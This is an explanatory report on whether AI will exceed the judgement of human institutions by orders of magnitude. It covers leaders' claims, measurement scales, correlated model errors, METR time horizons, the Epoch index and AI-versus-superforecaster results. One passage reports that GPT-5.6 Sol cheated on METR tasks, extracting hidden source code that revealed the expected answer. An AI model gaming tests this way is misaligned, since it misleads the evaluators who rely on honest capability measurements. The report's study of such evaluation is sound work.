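# Will AI Outpace the Judgement of Human Institutions by Orders of Magnitude, and When? Claims, Evidence and Forecasts

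## The claim, and what "orders of magnitude" can measure

Governments, courts, armies and companies make decisions for large numbers of people, and until recently people did all the thinking behind those decisions. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write software, draft legal memos and answer medical questions. Several leaders of the companies that build or finance these models expect AI to reason far better than the people who run the world's institutions, perhaps within a few years, and one of them puts the margin at a factor of a thousand.

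An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so saying that AI will lead by "orders of magnitude" makes sense only for quantities that can be multiplied. A machine can work a thousand times as fast as a person, but it is much less clear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as wise.

### The claim in 2026

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the claim at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside them by the end of 2028. *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he also told the audience a superintelligence would at some point run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me". He said early versions of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. According to Outlook Business,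 Altman granted in the same speech that these projections could be wrong, but said they "bear serious consideration".

Those remarks concern companies and science. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind Claude, wrote about states in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asked the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a new country appears. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, "statesman, or technologist", and it takes ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. Later in the essay he imagined the same population as a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who unified Germany, advising a government on diplomacy and military strategy. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had raised the population to 100 million and assigned 10 million of them to military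 strategy alone. If a country three years behind faced such a power, he wrote, it could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. He warned in the January essay that nothing in it was meant to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, applies the multiplier to intelligence itself. In an interview that the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 covered in *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈* in October 2026, he said that AI would without doubt become a thousand times smarter than people, however one defines the term. His interviewer recalled an earlier figure of ten thousand. Son has bet much of SoftBank's money on AI, and Altman and Amodei sell it, so all three have a financial interest in high estimates.

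The comparison has since reached policy. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable. Enforcing such limits requires measuring machines and people on the same scale.

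President Donald Trump has taken to calling AI "superior intelligence". *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026), by an association of former US national security officials and its director, Steven Cash, objects that "artificial" describes a thing that people made and may govern, while "superior" describes a hierarchy with people at the bottom. This objection is about who rules, so it would still apply if every forecast about AI's capability came true. The suggestion that a sufficiently able AI should take over government altogether, which *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) credits to the blogger Scott Alexander, is also about who should rule. A surgeon usually knows more than the patient but still needs the patient's consent, and likewise no prediction about whether AI will judge better settles who should decide.

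### What an institution adds to its members

Institutional judgement is the quality of the decisions an organisation reaches through its officials, rules and procedures. It can differ greatly from the ability of any one member.

A drug regulator is an example of the division of labour. A toxicologist reads the animal studies, a statistician reads the trial and a physician weighs the side effects, so the agency can reach a sound verdict on a file that none of them could judge alone. The agency also keeps records of past approvals that went wrong, and a reviewer who joined last month works under rules that older colleagues wrote after those failures.

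An institution's judgement depends as much on its procedure as on the talent of its members. In April 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved the landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba after meetings in which few advisers spoke against it, and the invasion collapsed within three days. In October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles on the island, he called on many of the same advisers. This time they split into groups, wrote rival plans and criticised each other's drafts, and Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that they would talk freely. The psychologist Irving Janis made the two cases famous as a lesson in group decisions.

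Two further features, accountability and consent, have little to do with intelligence. Voters, courts or superiors can punish the person who signs a bad official decision. A decision also has to be accepted by the people it affects, since even a tax that economists consider ideal raises nothing if the public refuses to pay. These requirements cause some of the slowness that frustrates AI companies. Amodei concedes that policy often moves slowly for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them in haste.

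A model that reasons better than the median minister therefore does not necessarily make better decisions than the ministry as a whole. But some ministries decide worse than their best clerk would, and those are easier to outperform.

### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most intellectual work. There is no agreed threshold, so forecasters each set their own. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so its test is performance in the labour market.

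Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, defines it slightly more strictly in *The Problem* (2024), as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". MIRI doubts that there will be a distinct "human-level" stage on the way. It expects weak systems to mix subhuman and superhuman skills, and strong ones to be well outside the human range.

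Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", and his definition is more concrete than most. The model is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, carries out tasks that last days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The fields he names are biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. In most of these fields, someone can check the result, for example by running the program. He does not list statecraft, and he mentions statesmen only in his analogy of an imaginary country. That analogy rests on an assumption about how far skill in checkable fields carries over to fields where feedback is slow and people dispute what counts as success.

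### Where a factor of ten makes sense

A ratio makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, where zero means none of the thing being measured. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water.

Speed has a true zero, so one speed can meaningfully be called orders of magnitude greater than another. MIRI points out that modern transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that models already produce prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human. The first figure compares components, not how fast whole systems think. Amodei's estimate for whole systems, 10 to 100 times human speed, is five or six orders of magnitude smaller. His own figures also vary. He describes an imaginary country whose AI works "hundreds of times faster" than people, but which takes only ten actions for every one that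 others take.

Cost works the same way. If a consultant charges $5,000 for a memo and a model produces one for $5, the ratio is a thousand. The number of copies can also be compared as a ratio, since a country has one foreign minister and a data centre could run a million instances of a model. Task length also has a zero point, so researchers can speak of a model's time horizon doubling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

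Error rates can improve by orders of magnitude, but the size of the gain depends on how it is expressed. If an agency cuts its error rate from 10% to 1%, errors fall tenfold, while accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, a gain of one tenth. Unavoidable errors also limit the possible improvement. Suppose an official gets 30% of forecasts wrong, and 25 of those 30 percentage points come from events that nobody could have foreseen. A perfect judge would still get 25% wrong, so the error rate could fall by a factor of 1.2 at most. The unavoidable error rate is close to zero in arithmetic and probably high in foreign policy, though nobody knows how high.

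We cannot calculate ratios of skill from ranks. If a model finishes first in a tournament and a diplomat finishes tenth, the gap in skill may be vast or trivial.

An IQ score is close to being a rank. Test makers set the average at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so a score gives a person's place relative to other people. Someone with an IQ of 140 is therefore not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195, and an IQ of 10,000 has no meaning. Son's thousandfold lead is supposed to hold on any definition of intelligence, but it is meaningless if intelligence is defined as IQ, the most familiar definition.

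Elo ratings, which are used in chess, predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. But a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a gap of 800 to a hundred to one, so Elo can express orders of magnitude as odds of winning. Estimating those odds requires many games with a clear winner, and a cabinet makes most of its decisions only once. Index scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark results into one number, have a zero and a unit that their makers chose.

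A small gap in judgement can produce a huge gap in results. A trader with a 51% chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 independent bets. Amodei's swordsmen example is also about results, since it describes who wins. Comparing results is the most defensible way to read "orders of magnitude" in strategy, but results also depend on weapons, money and luck, so a lopsided victory is poor evidence of how much better the winner's judgement was.

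### Ten thousand copies of one adviser

An official at a foreign ministry might answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sanction will work or whether a government will fall. If a model does the same job 100 times as fast and the ministry runs 10,000 copies, together they produce a million times as much analysis as the official. In one working day, the copies do work that would take the official more than 4,000 years.

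This kind of arithmetic alone may be enough to make Altman's 2028 statement true. "Intellectual capacity" has no standard unit, but if it means the number of minds multiplied by their speed, Amodei's 50 million geniuses working at 100 times human speed are equivalent to five billion people. Two such groups would exceed the world's population of about eight billion. On that reading, the statement could come true even if no single copy had better judgement than a competent clerk.

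Now suppose each copy is right 60% of the time and the ministry goes with the majority. If all the copies make the same errors, every vote is unanimous and the majority is still right 60% of the time, so the millionfold increase does not improve accuracy.

If their errors are independent, three copies reach a correct majority 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one copy. This is the chance that all three are right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432). In general, for an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k) over every k above n/2, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The French mathematician Condorcet published the principle, now called the jury theorem, in 1785.

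| Copies voting | Same errors always | Same answer on half the questions | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 101 | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 80% | above 99.99% |

In the third column, all the copies give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest. Accuracy then levels off at 80%, however many copies are added. The theorem also implies that majority voting reduces accuracy when each adviser is wrong more often than right. On questions where each adviser is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 independent advisers is right about 2% of the time.

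Copies of a single model have the same training and so begin near the "same errors" column. Buying models from several companies reduces the overlap in errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give a third. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer. It was also greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Part of the link with accuracy could be an artefact, because strong models miss few questions and a faulty answer key would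 mark them all wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to do the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak enough that any competent firm would have passed them over. Still, the 20 firms acted much more like a single employer, and ministries or courts that consult the same few models could too.

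Forecasting is closer to the ministry's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. This measure exaggerates how alike the models are. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone, so two unconnected forecasters who answered 50% to every question would show a perfect correlation. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models agree "too much" only relative to a baseline, which the analyst sets by choosing which models and questions to include. The evidence shows that current models are far from independent, but it does not establish how far.

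Officials' judgements are not independent either, because officials attend the same universities and read the same briefings. In 2002 the intelligence services of several countries wrongly believed that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction. Institutions try to counter this with secret ballots, opposing counsel and appeals to different judges. An AI system could use similar methods, with different models reading different documents and some of them instructed to attack the majority view. Amodei pictures copies that work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups that have extra training in one speciality, rather than 10,000 identical voters.

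Making more attempts leads to a better result when the attempts are easy to check. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a valid one, and a checker can discard the rest. Landymore mentions an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, among the events of late 2026, and mathematics is a field where this kind of checking is possible. A minister with a thousand ceasefire plans has no comparable way to find the one that would work.

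### Three claims to test separately

The first claim is that AI will produce more analysis per hour and per dollar than an institution's staff can. These units all have a true zero, so the difference can be expressed in orders of magnitude, and a factor of a thousand is plausible. The claim is already true for raw text. It is unclear how much of the output anyone can use, since a minister still reads at human speed.

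Whether AI makes better decisions is a separate question. To test it, the AI and the institution need the same cases, the same information and a standard that both sides accept, such as what later happened. The test should compare the AI with the institution's actual decisions, including appeals and reconsiderations, because outperforming one tired official is much easier. The result can be expressed in error rates or money, but not as an IQ.

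Another version of the claim is about pace. Amodei argues that while Congress spends several years on a law, AI could advance from a curiosity to his "country of geniuses", and he fears that even the early policy responses of 2026 run at least a year behind. Testing this requires measuring both how fast capability grows and how long an institution needs to change its rules. That time can shrink, since institutions can adopt AI themselves, and a ministry that uses the same models as its rivals improves along with them. The claim about pace could hold even if the claim about better decisions fails, because a model with no better judgement than a legislator can still change faster than legislators can write rules for it.

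## Capability trends: task length and benchmark indices

To test whether AI capability grows faster than institutions can change their rules, researchers need a measure of capability they can track from year to year. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one index.

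### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (the square root of 2 × 8), rather than the five hours an ordinary average would give. METR uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable human times.

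An AI model then attempts the same tasks, six times each, with tools for running commands and editing files. A program scores every run. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model exploited a flaw in the test instead of solving the task.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer. The models that METR tested for METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. One way to write it is

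P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A government office would want a success rate higher than 50% or 80%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, then b is about 0.84, and the curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about four minutes or less. That figure is an extrapolation into a part of the curve where METR has little data. METR does not publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

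A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted a group of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

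### Growth since 2019 and the readings of 2026

The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days, but was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

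The recent figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023 and 109 days for the period since 2024. With the new tasks, the task-length estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although neither model had changed.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
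|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

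The intervals widen because the best models now solve most of the tasks, which leaves few hard ones to tell the models apart. The enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

METR's highest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. It rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned the same day that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

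In June, METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how fragile the measurements had become. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR (2026) counted such runs as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. That month it also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that it could not set an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

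On 20 November, METR released an updated chart that includes tasks that would take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research and development (R&D) are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, close to METR's 131 days.

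People who follow this work closely have underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take that number literally but said her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

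### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years. Early models score near zero on it, later ones score near 100%, and it can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by fitting many benchmarks together. Each model receives a capability score C, and each benchmark receives a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected result is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

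A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If two models took different tests, they can still be compared through other models that took both.

The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so the data do not determine where zero lies or how large a point is. Epoch AI chose both when it launched the index, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50 instead, every score would be 100 points lower and the index would predict the same benchmark results. Percentage gains in the score are therefore meaningless. A rise from 160 to 174 is a gain of about 9%, but on the shifted scale the same improvement runs from 60 to 74, a gain of 23%.

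A 14-point gain multiplies the odds of a correct answer by an amount that depends on the benchmark's slope. At a slope of 0.1 per point, the odds roughly quadruple, which raises a score of 50% to 80%. At a slope of 0.05, they double, which raises 50% to 67%.

Gregory Lewis (2026) doubts that even differences between scores mean much. *General capability* argues that AI has no scale on which each unit represents the same improvement, as each degree does for temperature. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but a small gain in score could reflect a huge gain in real ability, or the reverse.

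With that caution, the index shows that AI capabilities are still improving quickly. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that it had scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the gain was equal to about four months of progress at that rate. On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

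Progress seems to have accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures, including the ECI and METR's horizon, against a straight trend line from 2023 onward, and three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit had separate lines for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

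### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Public models show only part of the trend, because companies use stronger ones internally before releasing them. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

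The published evidence comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. "Twice" is valid arithmetic even though the index has no true zero, because the arbitrary zero and unit cancel out when METR divides one rate of gain by another. The comparison still assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down, which Lewis disputes.

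Other ways of analysing the same data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: older Anthropic scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The internal models matter a good deal to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

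METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

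That reason is plausible, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received a job offer and declined it.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from METR's result. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total (1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1). Cotra uses a range of two to three. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in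 methods, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that the speed-up needed today is about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

On these figures, making research work ten times faster doubles the pace of improvement. A ministry that did its analysis ten times faster might see a similarly reduced gain, since it would also have to wait for trials, data and votes.

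Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained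 doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

In early November Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, expectation alone is enough. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, reads the public evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met the threshold.

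### From three hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from the 80% horizon of May 2026, 3 hours 6 minutes, to 2,000 hours is an increase of about 645 times, or slightly more than nine doublings (2^9 = 512). METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at very similar rates, so its doubling times can serve for either. Counting from 8 May 2026 gives these dates:

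| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | 80% horizon of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | May 2031 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | September 2029 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | August 2028 |

If the true horizon in May was half the starting value, each date comes only one doubling time later, which is three to seven months. Larger errors matter more, and the lowest and highest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24, or more than four and a half doublings. The choice of how to score cheating could therefore shift a date by about 20 months on the 131-day trend.

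METR found that an exponential curve fits the trend from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks exponential at first, so the good fit so far doesn't rule out a ceiling. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest the opposite, since AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

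Nobody could easily confirm a 2,000-hour reading, because timing one person on one such task would take a year, and METR had human times for few tasks longer than a day. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts of superintelligence build on trends of this kind, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may well be right, but the dates in the table depend on extrapolating to longer tasks as well as to future models.

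### From software tasks to institutional work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR does not claim this. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The human experts know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who have far less context than a permanent secretary who has run a department for ten years.

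The tasks also have no opponents, whereas a finance ministry that closes one tax loophole faces advisers who immediately look for another. And many official decisions have no natural length. A cabinet can decide in ten minutes to send troops abroad, and a time horizon does not measure how hard it is to decide well. A court's yearly workload may run to thousands of hours, but METR would count it as many separate cases, just as it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks.

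METR has studied other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Exponential growth supports the case for AI, because it can make even a large gap a short delay. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's but doubles every 131 days is less than seven doublings behind, or about two years and five months. But nobody has measured such a trend for cabinet decisions or diplomacy, where people may not agree on what counts as a success.

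Evidence from messier work shows a large gap between passing a test and doing a job. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes AI-written code that often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. Those models are now old, but METR also saw problems with a newer one, Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. It solved software tasks that had defeated every earlier public model METR had tested, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

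METR's November update tested judgement more directly. Models had to design new tests of AI capability, and METR's researchers, who design such tests for a living, considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a ministry that had AI write many drafts and pick one might not get the best one. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and said that much more work was needed. Training is one likely cause of the models' weak results. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer at once, and it is harder to apply to a choice such as which research direction to pursue, where success is slow to appear.

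## Forecasting and persuasion: AI against professionals

Forecasts are easier to score than research plans because the event either happens or doesn't. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made their scepticism about superintelligence testable. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

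Narayanan and Kapoor start from chess, where computers play far better than people because the game rewards long, fast calculation. They think speed matters this much in few real-world tasks. In many other tasks, they argue, most of the remaining error is irreducible because it comes from chance in the events themselves, and trained people already score close to the best possible.

If they are right, AI should catch up with the best human forecasters and then stall. They did not define how large a lead would be "meaningful". They also admitted they did not know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting (giving a 90% probability to things that happen 70% of the time) or limited patience in persuasion.

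### How well people forecast

Political experts in general are easy to beat at forecasting. Starting in the 1980s, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of probability forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that their forecasts were on average little better than giving every outcome the same chance, and worse than formulas that extrapolate recent trends. Experts who explained most events with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many ideas.

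Tetlock then looked for people who could do better. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won it with thousands of volunteers. Each year the project picked roughly the best 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Most did well again the next year, so luck alone cannot explain their results. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, adds that teams consistently beat individuals in the project's randomised trials.

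Governments publish little about the accuracy of their own intelligence forecasts. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very good. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened more often than they had said. In the United States, a Washington Post column reported in 2013 that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than analysts who could read secret material. But the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, so part of the gap may reflect how each side combined its members' forecasts. Public contests between AI and people don't include analysts with access to secret material.

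### ForecastBench

The Brier score is the most common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

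ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on this kind of measure. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The superforecasters scored 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, so their error was a fifth lower. At the time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

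Nine months later, the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the highest-ranked, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

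Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that equally skilled forecasters would show a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google systems were about 0.15. These p-values are too high to establish a difference in skill, but that doesn't mean there is none.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated statistics such as share prices, and "market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary dataset table. On market questions, which more often concern one-off events, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median.

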